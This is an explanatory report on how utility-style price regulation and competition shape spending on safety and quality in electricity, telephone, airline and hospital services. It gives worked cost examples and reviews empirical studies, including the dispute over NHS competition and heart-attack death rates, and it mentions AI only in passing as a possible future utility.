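# Utility Regulation, Competition and Investment in Safety: Airlines, Railways, Electricity and Frontier AI

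## How can a service be regulated as a utility and still be competitive?

Public-utility regulation is the set of rules that governments apply to essential services such as electricity, water, railways and telephones. These rules may cover prices, entry into the business, a duty to serve, equal treatment of customers and company structure. Many services under such rules have several providers that compete on price, quality and speed, although people often think of utilities as monopolies. Households in Britain choose among energy suppliers, while a regulator limits what those suppliers may charge. Airlines in the United States compete for passengers and set their own fares, but must meet federal safety rules to fly. Both are combined regimes, in which utility rules apply to some layers or aspects of the service and competition governs the rest.

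The mix of regulation and competition matters for safety because it determines who pays for preventing accidents. Under some rules, customers pay through a price the regulator approves. Under others, the provider pays out of its profit and recovers the money only if safer service wins or keeps customers.

### What makes a service a candidate

No checklist determines which businesses are utilities. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, compares the legal test to a family resemblance. Railways, banks, pipelines, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths have all been treated as utilities at various times. Most utilities provide something people need in order to do something else, such as electricity or rail freight, so a failure or a high price affects every activity that depends on the service. Most also have some feature that weakens competition.

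The best-studied of these features is economies of scale. Suppose an electricity grid for a town of 200,000 homes costs $100 million a year to own and maintain, plus $50 a year for each home it serves. One company can cover its costs by charging each home $550 a year. If a second company builds a rival grid and the two split the town evenly, each has to recover $100 million from 100,000 homes, and the break-even price rises to $1,050. The town's grid is therefore a natural monopoly. *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024) defines a natural monopoly by the inequality C(X + Y) < C(X) + C(Y), meaning that serving two groups of customers together always costs less than serving them separately.

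An unregulated monopoly could charge far more than $550, which is the case for controlling its price. But if the regulator set the price at $50, the cost of serving one more home, the company would lose its whole $100 million. Netz (1998), in a survey of price regulation, explains that a regulator with no subsidy to offer can instead aim for the lowest price that covers all costs.

Network effects and switching costs can weaken competition even in industries without pipes or wires. A telephone network is worth more to each subscriber the more people it reaches, so the largest network attracts new subscribers. A customer who would have to replace equipment or retrain staff to switch providers may stay even when a rival is cheaper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water, and a growing number of commentators want to apply utility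 law to AI companies.

### The tools

In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen points out that scholars use "public utility" to mean a type of resource, a type of regulation, or both. The regulation is easier to define because it consists of a few recurring tools.

Price control, entry control and the duty to serve are usually parts of a single bargain. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes this bargain for electricity. An American state gives a company a territory that no rival may enter. In return, the company lets the state control its prices and investments, and must serve the customers in that territory, including those it would rather turn away.

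Equal treatment rules began with the railways. American railroads secretly gave Standard Oil and other large shippers rebates of up to 50%, while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. Legislators responded by making companies publish their prices, known as tariffs, and charge every similar customer the published amount. Rules on access need rules on price as well, because a company that must serve everyone can still exclude a customer by quoting an unaffordable price.

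Structural separation is a stricter rule, which forbids the owner of a shared network or input from competing in the business that depends on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying commodities produced by companies in which they held a stake, with one commodity exempt, so that a railroad had no goods of its own to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that separation is also easier to enforce than equal treatment. An official can readily find out whether a railroad owns a mine, but would need to inspect constantly to find out whether it gives that mine's wagons a slightly better timetable.

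### Two ways to control a price

Under cost-of-service regulation, the regulator adds up what it costs to provide the service, including a return for investors, and sets prices that will bring in that sum. Joskow and Schmalensee give the formula that American state commissions use for electricity networks:

R = O&M + D + r × RAB + F

R is the revenue the company may collect in a year. O&M is its operating and maintenance cost, and D is the year's depreciation. RAB, the regulatory asset base, is the original cost of the company's equipment minus its depreciation so far, and r is the rate of return the regulator allows on it. F covers other items such as property taxes.

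For example, a company might have $250 million of operating costs, $40 million of depreciation, $24 million of other costs and an asset base of $1 billion. Half of its financing is debt at 8%, a tenth is preferred stock at 6%, and the rest is ordinary shares on which the regulator allows 10%. The overall rate of return, r, is therefore 8.6%, and the return is $86 million, so the company may collect $400 million. If it sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

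The arithmetic is simple, but commission staff and consumer groups challenge the company's figures, and the commission can strike out costs it finds unreasonable. In 2023, for example, Georgia's commission struck out $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. A cost's pass-through is the share of it that the regulator lets the company recover from customers. Prices stay roughly constant between reviews, which may be years apart, though the company typically passes fuel and other costs outside its control straight on to customers.

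A price cap sets a ceiling for some years ahead. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, writes it as

p₁ = p₀ × (1 + RPI − x)

where p₀ is the starting price, RPI is the rate of inflation and x is the yearly gain in productivity that the regulator expects. With a starting price of 10 cents, inflation of 3% and an x of 2%, next year's ceiling is 10.1 cents. The formula typically runs for about five years. A company that cuts its costs by more than x requires keeps the difference, and one that overspends bears the loss, until the regulator examines actual costs again and picks a new p₀ and a new x. Cost-of-service regulation never disappears entirely, then, because the regulator usually needs something like it to find the starting price.

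### Economic regulation and safety regulation

Economic regulation controls prices, profits, entry and terms of service. Safety regulation sets legal requirements for equipment, staff, procedures or accident risk, whatever prices the company charges. In *Regulation*, Litan places safety rules in the broader category of social regulation, which corrects markets where customers lack the information they need or where buyers and sellers ignore externalities, the harms and benefits to people outside the transaction.

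A licensing requirement can protect existing firms from competition, or it can protect customers. American bank regulators used to ask whether another bank was needed before they granted a charter, which protected existing banks from rivals. They now ask whether the new bank has enough capital and reputable owners, which protects depositors.

Since a government can adopt price control and safety rules independently of each other, there are four possible combinations.

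| | Safety rules specific to the industry | No such rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Prices controlled** | Nuclear plants that US utilities own under state price regulation | Local telephone service under US state price controls |
| **Prices free** | US airlines since the late 1970s | Cloud computing |

The right-hand column is approximate. Telephone and cloud companies must follow general laws on workplaces, buildings and data. "No such rules" means only that no agency licenses them to prevent accidents, as one does for airlines. Few industries have price control but no safety rules, perhaps because networks large enough to need price control tend to carry something dangerous.

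The U.S. federal government began to dismantle its control of transport prices, including air fares, in the late 1970s, but airline safety rules stayed in force. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, which outside researchers prepared for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2001, describes the same pattern in American railways and British nuclear power, where governments loosened economic regulation or restructured the industries but did not deregulate safety. "Deregulation" in this literature almost always means economic deregulation, so any effect on accidents has to come indirectly, through what companies can afford and what they choose to spend.

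### Three ways to combine utility rules with competition

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, observes that economic regulation sometimes promotes competition and sometimes limits it for the sake of another public goal. For example, rivals can enter a market if a rule opens the network to all companies, but not if one company has an exclusive territory. Regimes that combine utility regulation with competition differ in how much of the service they open to rivals.

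The American electricity industry combines competition in generation, and in some states in retail sales, with regulation of the wires. Until the 1980s most economists and officials believed that the whole business was a natural monopoly, from the power station to the meter. Joskow and Schmalensee describe how that view gave way. Economies of scale in generation turned out to be limited within most regions, so several owners of power stations could compete, but a second set of wires still made no sense. Independent producers, whose prices no commission sets, now generate about 45% of the electricity that American retail customers use. In thirteen states and the District of Columbia, all customers can also choose who sells them electricity. The power still travels over regulated wires, which account for just under 40% of the average bill. Competition among generators depends on good rules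 for the wires, because a generator can't sell its power if the grid owner refuses to connect it. The same federal agency oversees the safety of a nuclear reactor whether its owner sells at a regulated price or a market price.

In aviation, some aspects of the service are regulated and others are left to competition. An American airline sets its own fares, but federal safety rules still apply to its maintenance, its pilots' qualifications and the hours they work. The airline has no regulated layer that earns a secure return, so it pays for complying with those rules out of fares that rivals can undercut. Litan gives the usual reason for keeping licences after price controls end, which is that a bad provider could do substantial or irreparable damage.

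British energy suppliers compete for households under a regulated price cap. Around 20 million households are on default tariffs, where the regulator, Ofgem, caps both the charge for each unit of energy and the daily standing charge. For a typical household, the cap works out at £1,723 a year at the end of 2026 and rises to £2,166 in the new year, according to Ofgem's *Energy price cap to rise by 26% from January 2027*. About 10 million more households have fixed deals, which the cap does not cover. Suppliers compete below the cap. Ofgem's *Energy price cap will fall by 7% from April* reports that customers on fixed tariffs had paid around £115 less on average over the previous year than those on the cap.

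Despite its name, this ceiling works differently from the price cap in Joskow's formula. Ofgem resets it every three months to follow the cost of supplying energy, so a jump in gas prices reaches customers within months instead of reducing suppliers' profits for years. Britain uses a multi-year cap of the kind Joskow describes for the local companies that own the wires. A British electricity bill therefore combines two of these arrangements, with regulated charges for the network and a ceiling on retail prices under which suppliers compete.

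### Safety that customers can see, and reliability

Competition rewards a provider for qualities that its customers notice. A passenger can see a broken seat belt, but most of the work that keeps an aircraft safe happens out of sight, in hangars and training centres. Accident records are a poor substitute for seeing that work, because accidents are so rare. Suppose a careful airline averages one fatal accident in 5 million flights, a careless one averages one in 2.5 million, and each makes 200,000 flights a year. Over ten years, the careful airline has a 67% chance of no fatal accidents and the careless one has a 45% chance. Both could easily have spotless records, and passengers could not tell from those records which airline was safer.

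Disclosure has limits. Litan notes that few people read the long leaflets that come with their medicines, and that governments may impose a standard directly if they conclude that people cannot act on what companies disclose. Disclosure also does little about externalities. Someone who lives beside a railway line that carries chlorine is not the railway's customer, so they cannot respond to the risk by switching to a safer competitor.

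Reliability is the share of time a service works as promised, and customers notice lapses at once. A household that loses power for two hours in a year has had electricity 99.98% of the time but will remember the outage. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) distinguishes everyday reliability, which regulators measure by the frequency and length of outages, from resilience, the ability to limit the damage from rare events such as hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks. Everyday outages are common enough for regulators to tie financial incentives to them. For instance, Hawaii penalises its utilities when service falls significantly below its historic level.

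Spending on reliability often improves safety too, since a well-maintained turbine is less likely to stop or break apart. But the two can conflict. A company that switches off a power line in high wind to avoid starting a fire makes its service safer but less reliable, and outage statistics measure only the hours without power.

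## How does the way prices are set change what a provider spends on safety?

A regulated company with no rivals might sell 100 million units of a service a year at $10 each. If each unit costs $8 to supply, the company takes in $1 billion, spends $800 million and keeps $200 million. Whether its managers spend more to make the service better or safer depends on how much of the benefit the company can collect and how much of the cost it can pass on to customers. The method of setting prices affects both.

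### Quality and the marginal customer

When a monopoly is free to set its price but charges every customer the same, it can't charge more to the customers who value quality most. If it improves the service, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one closest to giving up the service. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) traces the market's failure to the fact that prices carry no information about how much the other customers value quality.

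Suppose a monopoly has 1 million customers and could build a backup line for $50 million a year. The line is worth $100 a year to the average customer but only $20 to the marginal one. The company could raise its price by only $20 and collect $20 million a year, so it doesn't build the line, although its customers would gain $100 million. A monopoly can also spend too much. If the line were worth $60 to the marginal customer and $30 to the average one, the company would build it and collect $60 million a year, although the line would be worth only $30 million to its customers, less than it costs.

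In symbols, let P(x, q) be the price at which the company can sell x units of quality q. Let P_q be the rise in that price, and C_q the rise in cost, from a little more quality. The company improves quality until

x × P_q(x, q) = C_q

while the best level for society satisfies

∫ P_q(v, q) dv = C_q, with v running from 0 to x.

The first equation multiplies the marginal customer's valuation of quality by the number of units, and the second adds up every customer's valuation. They give the same result only if the marginal customer's valuation equals the average.

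If a price cap is below the price the company would have chosen, the company can't raise its price when quality improves. It gains only the margin on any extra units it sells. In the base case the margin is $2, so an improvement that costs $20 million a year has to raise sales by 10 million units, or 10%, to pay for itself. If the regulator lowers the cap to $9, the margin falls to $1 and the required increase doubles to 20 million units. In *Price Regulation and Quality*, Weisman (2002) derives the general result that a lower cap reduces investment in quality, provided that some second-order effects are small.

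Under a price cap, the company earns nothing from the benefit that better quality brings to existing customers, so it stops improving quality too early. In *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995) credit this result to a footnote in Spence's article. An unregulated monopoly may supply too much or too little quality, but one with a capped price supplies too little.

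This conclusion has two qualifications. A telephone company with a reputation for bad local service may lose long-distance or internet customers, who can choose another provider, and Weisman shows that having these side businesses increases the company's investment in quality. Some quality also depends more on effort than on investment. In a 2002 model by Kidokoro, cited in Ovaere's *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility* (2017), a price cap lowers quality that comes from investment but raises quality that comes from effort.

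### Who pays for a safety measure

Customers rarely notice the work that prevents accidents, so a safety measure may attract no extra sales. Suppose a company can take a measure that costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $5 billion of harm. The company would bear $1 billion of this, through damage to its own property and compensation to victims, and the other $4 billion is an externality. The measure prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society, but it saves the company only $10 million a year.

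Whether the company takes the measure depends on the pricing rule, which a simple formula can describe:

R = a + (1 − b)C

The regulator allows the company revenue of R = a + (1 − b)C, where a is an amount fixed in advance, C is the company's cost, b is the share of cost that the company bears, and 1 − b is the pass-through. Profit is R − C = a − bC, so each extra dollar of cost lowers profit by b dollars. The value of b is 0 under pure cost-of-service regulation and 1 under a pure price cap.

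The measure costs the company $20 million × b and saves it $10 million in expected accident losses, so the company takes the measure only if b is below 0.5.

| Share of cost the company bears (b) | Price per unit with the measure | Paid by customers | Paid by the company | Change in the company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.20 | $20 million | $0 | +$10 million |
| 0.25 | $10.15 | $15 million | $5 million | +$5 million |
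| 0.5 | $10.10 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $0 | $20 million | −$10 million |

These figures assume that the company pays its accident losses out of profit. If the regulator let it pass on those losses at the same rate as other costs, the saving would shrink to $10 million × b, which is less than the cost of the measure at any b above 0. The company has a reason to act only if the regulator lets it pass on a larger share of the cost of preventing an accident than of the cost of having one.

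Real values of b vary widely. In Ovaere's 2017 list, b is 0.3 for Australian electricity networks, between 0.44 and 0.59 for water companies in England and Wales, at or just under 0.5 for British electricity networks, 0.6 for Norwegian ones and 1 for Dutch electricity distribution. With no other incentive, the company in the example would take the measure in Australia, be nearly indifferent if it ran a British electricity network, and not take it in Norway or the Netherlands.

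A regulator could set b at 0 everywhere, but then the company would have little reason to control its costs. It would even gain from a safety measure that cost $20 million and prevented only $5 million of harm, as long as the measure saved the company something. The rewards for cutting costs can be large. In 2015–16 the owner of the transmission network in England and Wales spent £644 million less than its allowance of £1,805 million. With a b of 0.4689, it kept about £302 million of the difference. But a regulator can't easily tell a more efficient company from one that has put off maintenance.

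Some plans vary b with the company's earnings. *Price Regulation and Incentives* (Sappington, 2000) describes a typical earnings-sharing plan for American telephone companies. The company keeps everything it earns while its return on capital is between 10% and 14%. It shares gains equally with customers between 14% and 16%, and shares shortfalls equally between 8% and 10%. Customers receive all further gains above 16% and bear all further shortfalls below 8%. The company therefore pays the full cost of a safety measure in an ordinary year, but none of it in a very good or very bad one.

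A price cap can also lead a company to delay safety spending, because the cap lasts only until the next review. Suppose the company is under a five-year cap, bears all its costs until the review, and recovers the measure's costs in full from then on. If it starts the measure in the first year, it pays $100 million before the review and avoids $100 million of expected losses over ten years. If it waits until the fifth year, it pays $20 million and avoids $60 million over the same ten years. The company does better by waiting, but the public lives with the higher risk for four more years.

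Rules for unexpected costs can also encourage a company to delay safety spending. Brown and Sappington describe "re-opener" clauses, which let a company ask for more revenue before the next review if its costs jump for reasons outside its control, such as a government order to improve network security. A plan might consider only changes of more than 2% in the company's cost or revenue. The $20 million measure would exceed that threshold by adding 2.5% to costs. Managers therefore have a reason to wait for a safety regulator to order the measure, because the company might then recover the money, but it could not if they chose the measure themselves.

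### Why utilities may prefer equipment to maintenance

Cost-of-service regulation lets a utility earn a return on its capital spending but not on its operating costs. If the allowed return is higher than investors require, the company profits from spending on equipment but not from spending on wages.

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a company in this position doesn't produce at the lowest cost. Let K be its capital, s the return the regulator allows on it, and i the return investors require. When the company earns exactly the allowed return, its revenue minus its operating costs is sK. Its profit after paying investors is

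sK − iK = (s − i)K

so it can increase its profit only by adding capital. It will go on replacing labour with equipment after that has stopped saving money. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives the conditions for this bias: the limit on returns must actually restrict the company, and the allowed return must exceed the cost of capital. The second condition is plausible because, as Brown and Sappington note, regulators tend to promise more than the minimum return to keep investment coming.

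Suppose a utility could prevent the same number of outages either by trimming trees for $20 million a year or by installing stronger poles for $300 million. The poles last 30 years, the regulator allows an 8% return and investors require 7%. In the first year, customers would pay $10 million in depreciation and $24 million in returns for the poles, 70% more than they would pay for trimming. But the the company would earn $3 million more than investors require from the poles, and no profit from trimming.

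Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* (2024) applies this argument to Houston, where Hurricane Beryl caused many of the region's 2.7 million power outages in July 2024. CenterPoint, the local network company, planned to replace wooden poles with metal ones. This would add to the capital on which it earns a return, while trimming trees would not.

The bias encourages safety measures that need equipment, such as buried cables and spare transformers, but not inspections, training or extra staff. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation could still be useful when a company chooses its own quality, because a bias toward capital can offset the company's tendency to supply too little quality if that quality comes from equipment.

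The bias towards equipment is weaker in practice than in the 1962 model, because prices stay fixed between reviews and commissions can disallow wasteful spending. British regulators go further and base a company's allowed revenue on the total cost it should need, whatever its mix of equipment and operating costs. Brown and Sappington point out that companies may still favour equipment if spending on it now increases their allowed revenue in the next period.

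### Penalties and rewards for quality

A regulator can also leave b alone and pay for quality directly. Ovaere adds a term to the revenue formula:

R = a + (1 − b)C + b_q × V × (q − q₀)

Here q is the quality the company delivers, q₀ is the target, V is the value customers place on a unit of quality, and b_q is the share of that value the company receives or forfeits. The company bears a share b of its costs, so it improves quality until b_q × V equals b times the cost of one more unit. If b_q equals b, it stops when one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to customers, and the regulator doesn't need to know that cost. In most of the countries Ovaere lists, b_q is 1 and b is around 0.5. Companies there receive the full value of better quality but pay only about half its cost, so the model predicts that they will improve quality beyond the point where it is worth the cost.

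The regulator still needs to know V, which should be the average customer's valuation. Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Quality of Service* lists surveys and complaints among the ways regulators try to estimate it. Britain set V at £16,000 for each megawatt-hour of electricity that its transmission networks failed to deliver. The network in England and Wales had a target of 316 undelivered megawatt-hours a year and recorded 135, 9 and 4 in the three years from 2013 to 2016. This earned it £12.8 million in total, about 4% of what it kept from underspending in 2015–16 alone.

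The amount at stake differs greatly between regulators. Hawaii's penalty starts when reliability falls more than one standard deviation below its historic level, and reaches at most 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points). British distribution companies could gain or lose up to 250 basis points.

A badly designed penalty can make quality worse. Weisman compares a penalty that takes a share of revenue with one that takes a share of profit. Both give the company a reason to meet the quality target. But under the revenue penalty, the company also expects to lose part of any extra revenue that better quality brings in, while still paying the whole cost of the improvement.

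For example, suppose an improvement costs the base-case company $20 million and brings in $21 million of revenue. The company is so far below its target that its chance of missing it is 90% without the improvement and 89.5% with it. If there is no penalty, the company makes the improvement because it gains $1 million. But if the company forfeits 10% of its revenue whenever it misses the target, the revenue it expects to keep is $910 million without the improvement and $929.6 million with it. The improvement then adds $19.6 million of expected revenue, which is less than its $20 million cost, so the company doesn't make it.

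A penalty of 10% of profit wouldn't have this effect. The company would expect to keep $182 million without the improvement and $183 million with it, because the penalty falls on revenue minus cost. But a company that expects to forfeit part of its profit has less reason to cut waste.

Idaho and Oregon are the only states that tried revenue sharing for telephone companies. They used it as a general rule rather than a penalty for poor quality, but it had the same flaw, and Weisman reports that both states abandoned it because of service problems. Weisman prefers publicity, such as notices in customers' bills saying whether the company met its targets. Publicity raises investment in quality without weakening the incentive to cut costs, but only if customers buy less from a company with bad results. A household served by only one electricity network can do little to buy less from it.

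Penalties are also harder to use for rare disasters than for everyday outages. Under a pure price cap, the base-case company would take the safety measure only if an accident cost it at least $2 billion, so the regulator would have to add a $1 billion penalty to the $1 billion the company already bears. That is five years' profit. Brown and Sappington explain that a penalty that pushes a company below a normal profit can lead it to underinvest or close, and that bankruptcy law limits what it will pay. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2019, facing billions of dollars in potential wildfire liabilities. Regulators therefore often order specific investments against extreme events and let the company recover the cost.

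### Evidence from electricity networks

Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on power cuts and telephone faults, which happen often enough to measure. The results apply to safety only to the extent that companies treat accident prevention the same way they treat reliability.

Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied American electricity distribution between 1993 and 1999. According to Brown and Sappington's summary, power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, which includes price caps, but not where the plan had explicit penalties for poor quality. The study also linked maintenance spending to the length of power cuts, which suggests that companies may have saved money by spending less on maintenance, at their customers' expense. But states chose their own rules, so those that adopted penalties may have differed in other ways, such as having more watchful regulators.

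British results partly fit the same pattern. Ajayi and colleagues (2022) found that quality rose when plans contained explicit incentives for it. But Domah and Pollitt (2001) found that quality also improved between 1985 and 1998, when newly privatised companies operated under price caps, so a cap alone evidently doesn't always make service worse.

The most detailed study, *Incentives to Quality and Investment* by Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, followed 115 zones of Italy's Enel Distribuzione from 2004 to 2009. The company delivered 86% of the country's distributed electricity. The regulator compared the average minutes of power cuts per customer in each district with a target. For each minute above the target, the company lost 18 euro cents per kilowatt of average household demand and 36 cents per kilowatt of other demand, and it gained the same amounts for each minute below. In a district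 with 10,000 kilowatts of each, one minute was worth €5,400. The targets became stricter each year, especially for the worst districts, and the scheme excluded exceptional events such as extreme weather.

Customers in the average zone lost power for 56 minutes a year. Cambini and colleagues first found that past rewards and penalties helped to predict later investment, but past investment did not predict later rewards or penalties. They then estimated the effects of rewards and penalties separately, allowing for each zone's sales growth and cash flow.

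| Zones, by average minutes of power cuts a year | What happened to investment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Best quarter (under 32) | Rose after rewards: by 0.4 percentage points for each extra percentage point of reward relative to capital |
| Middle half (32 to 73.9) | No clear effect of rewards or penalties |
| Worst quarter (over 73.9) | Rose after penalties: doubling the average penalty raised yearly investment from 5.8% of capital to about 6.2% |

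The result for the worst zones is less certain, since it rests on 86 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. Rewards were far more common than penalties. The average zone received €900,000 a year in rewards and paid €30,000 in penalties, so much of the money went to zones where it had no visible effect on investment. Cambini and colleagues suggest that regulators might use rewards and penalties only for very good or very bad performance.

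This study measures how zones responded to payments they had already received or made, so it misses investment made in anticipation of payments, which a well-designed scheme should encourage. Every zone was under the scheme, so there was no comparison group. The Italian rules also passed capital costs through to customers while capping operating costs, which may be why payments clearly affected investment but had no consistent effect on operating spending.

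### Evidence from telephone networks

Telephone regulation changed quickly in the 1990s. By 2000, more than 75% of American state commissions had put their major telephone companies under price caps (Abel 2000, *The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*), which gave researchers many states to compare.

Studies of US telephone service did not find a general decline in quality under incentive regulation. Sappington (2003) reviewed them in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality in the United States* and found that some aspects of service improved relative to rate-of-return regulation while others got worse. In data from 1991 to 2002, for example, incentive regulation was associated with faster installation and fewer reports of trouble, but also with more missed installation dates and longer delays in dealing with reported problems. Weisman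 (2002) saw little or no evidence that price regulation had lowered quality.

These results don't refute the theory, because telephone companies were also installing new technology and facing new competitors in the same years, and either could have improved service under any pricing rule. The results do suggest that the effect of a price cap depends on what customers notice and what else the company sells them. Electricity networks are closer to the single provider of the base case, and American evidence on these networks links incentive regulation without quality penalties to longer power cuts.

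### Where incentive regulation of networks stands

By the mid-2020s, few electricity networks were regulated under either system in its pure form. Joskow found in a 2024 review that most American states had introduced some form of incentive regulation for electricity distribution, usually called "performance-based regulation". About a dozen states had comprehensive plans in place, on the way or under study. None relied on a price cap alone. The typical plan runs for three to five years and combines a limit on prices or revenue with quality targets, profit sharing and provisions for revising the terms mid-plan, known as re-openers.

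British distribution companies are under a five-year plan that runs to 2028 and has separate incentives for cost and quality. American states have moved more slowly toward this kind of regulation, partly because their commissions have far fewer staff and smaller budgets than Ofgem. Regulation of American high-voltage transmission has changed least. Its owners still operate mainly under cost-of-service regulation, so customers pay for most of what they spend on safety.

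## When does competition raise safety spending, and when does it lower it?

A company with rivals can lose customers when it raises its price. Suppose several companies sell the same service, and each sells 100 million units a year at $10, with a cost of $8 a unit, like the monopoly in the base case. The safety measure costs each company $0.20 a unit, or $20 million a year, and reduces its expected accident losses by $10 million a year. Customers can't tell which companies have adopted the measure.

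If one company takes the measure alone and adds $0.20 to its price, the result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. With close rivals, the elasticity might be −5, so a 2% price rise loses the company 10% of its sales. It then gives up $20 million of margin to gain $10 million. Keeping the price at $10 is no better, because the company then pays the $20 million itself.

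If a safety regulator orders every company to take the measure, and they all raise their prices by $0.20, customers can't save money by switching. Some will buy less, but demand for the service as a whole responds less to price than demand for one company's service, with an elasticity of perhaps −0.5. Each company loses 1% of its sales, or about $2 million of margin, and still gains $10 million. All the companies are better off under the order, though none would have taken the measure without it.

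Competition can also raise spending on quality when customers can see some of it. Whether spending rises depends partly on who sets the price.

### Competition at a fixed price

If a regulator fixes the price, companies can compete only on quality. The monopoly under a price cap had to sell 10 million more units to pay for a $20 million improvement, and it could do so only by selling more to existing customers or attracting people who didn't yet use the service. A company with rivals can also take customers from them, so it has more reason to improve.

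This works only if the fixed price is higher than the cost of serving one more customer. If it is lower, the company loses money on each new customer and gains by letting quality fall. The OECD lists three conditions for hospital competition at regulated prices to help patients: patients can choose, they can observe at least part of the quality, and hospitals gain money or reputation by attracting them.

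Competition can also raise quality too far. If every company makes the $20 million improvement to win customers from the others, they may all end up with the customers they started with. Each has then spent $20 million, whether or not the improvement was worth that much to customers.

### Competition at free prices

Companies that set their own prices can attract customers with a lower price or with better quality. Dorfman and Steiner worked out the most profitable balance in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954). If each step up in quality adds the same amount to the cost of a unit, then

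quality spending ÷ price = e_q ÷ e_p

where e_q is the percentage rise in sales from 1% more quality, and e_p is the percentage fall in sales from a 1% higher price.

A company with an e_p of 2 and an e_q of 0.4 spends 20% of its price on quality. Suppose new rivals enter and e_p rises to 5. The company cuts that share to 10% if e_q rises only to 0.5, but increases it to 40% if e_q rises to 2. More competition can therefore raise or lower quality. For safety work that customers never see, e_q is close to zero, so the company spends only what it expects to save in accident losses.

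*Competition in health care* (Propper, 2018) applies the same reasoning to hospitals. If buyers care a lot about price, hospitals have a reason to skimp on quality that nobody measures. But when patients have generous insurance and hardly notice the price, hospitals compete on quality, or at least on the parts patients can judge.

### Two kinds of competition in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) tried competition at negotiated prices in the 1990s and at fixed prices in the 2000s. Patients paid nothing in either period.

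| | 1991–97 | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Hospitals and public buyers negotiated it | The government fixed it for each type of treatment |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | From 2006, patients, with advice from family doctors |
| Information on quality | Little, apart from waiting times | A public website from 2007, with death and infection rates |
| Financial surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | Hospitals that the regulator judged well run could keep them |

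Economists measured hospital quality mainly by the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) found slightly higher death rates in the 1990s where hospitals had more competitors. But the study compared different places, which might have had different death rates regardless of competition.

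*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) therefore used changes in policy over time. Ministers introduced competition between hospitals in 1991, promoted it until 1995, then played it down and, after 1997, discouraged it. The paper measured the competition each hospital faced from others within a 30-minute drive. Death rates were higher in the most competitive areas than in the least, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives that better technology saved.

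The published version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), also found that competition shortened waiting times. The theory predicts this, because buyers knew how long patients waited but had no figures on hospital death rates, which became public only in 1999. The result doesn't prove that care got worse overall. Emergency patients can't easily go elsewhere, so hospitals may have neglected them while improving care for patients who could.

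The fixed-price reform had the opposite result in the first studies. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) used records of more than 400,000 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. All of England gained patient choice in 2006, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. But choice means little where only one hospital is within reach, so the study compared areas with more and less competition before and after the reform.

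Before 2006, death rates were falling at about the same speed in more and less competitive areas. Afterwards they fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas one standard deviation more competitive; the average death rate was 13.82%. Going from two equal-sized hospitals to four made the decline 0.39 points a year faster. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year. To check that they weren't measuring a difference between cities and the countryside, they repeated the analysis using competition between secondary schools instead of hospitals, and found no effect.

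Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper reached a similar conclusion in *Death by Market Power* by comparing hospitals in 2003–04 and 2007–08. They measured competition by where patients would be expected to go, so that a good hospital's popularity wouldn't distort the measure. Deaths from heart attacks and from all causes fell more where hospitals faced more competition. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) reports Gaynor and his colleagues' estimate that the reform saved about 4,800 years of life annually.

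### The dispute over heart-attack deaths

Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) rejected these findings in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*. In *Bad science concerning NHS competition*, Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) mainly objected that the reform let patients choose where to have planned operations, while ambulance crews decide where to take heart-attack patients. They saw no way for choice over planned operations to affect whether heart-attack patients live. They credited the fall in deaths to better prevention and cardiac care, and pointed out that fewer than half of patients surveyed in 2008 remembered being offered a choice.

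Economists measure hospital quality by death rates from heart attacks because heart attack patients don't choose their hospital. If the sickest patients sought out the best hospitals, high death rates would make those hospitals look worse than they are. Cooper and colleagues assume that hospitals competing for planned operations improve their management generally, and that this also benefits emergency patients.

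In *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*, Bloom, Cooper and colleagues replied that hospitals with fewer heart-attack deaths also had lower overall mortality and more satisfied patients. They added that allowing for improvements in cardiac treatment increased the estimated benefit of competition. They also noted that their critics had not objected when similar methods and data showed that price competition in the 1990s raised death rates.

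Bevan and Skellern took a middle position. They found no significant relationship between a hospital's death rate and how much its patients said they benefited from hernia and hip operations. A hospital can have a good heart unit and a bad orthopaedic one, so heart-attack deaths may be a poor measure of quality in the planned operations hospitals were competing for. They thought the studies mainly showed that competition for planned surgery had not harmed the rest of the hospital.

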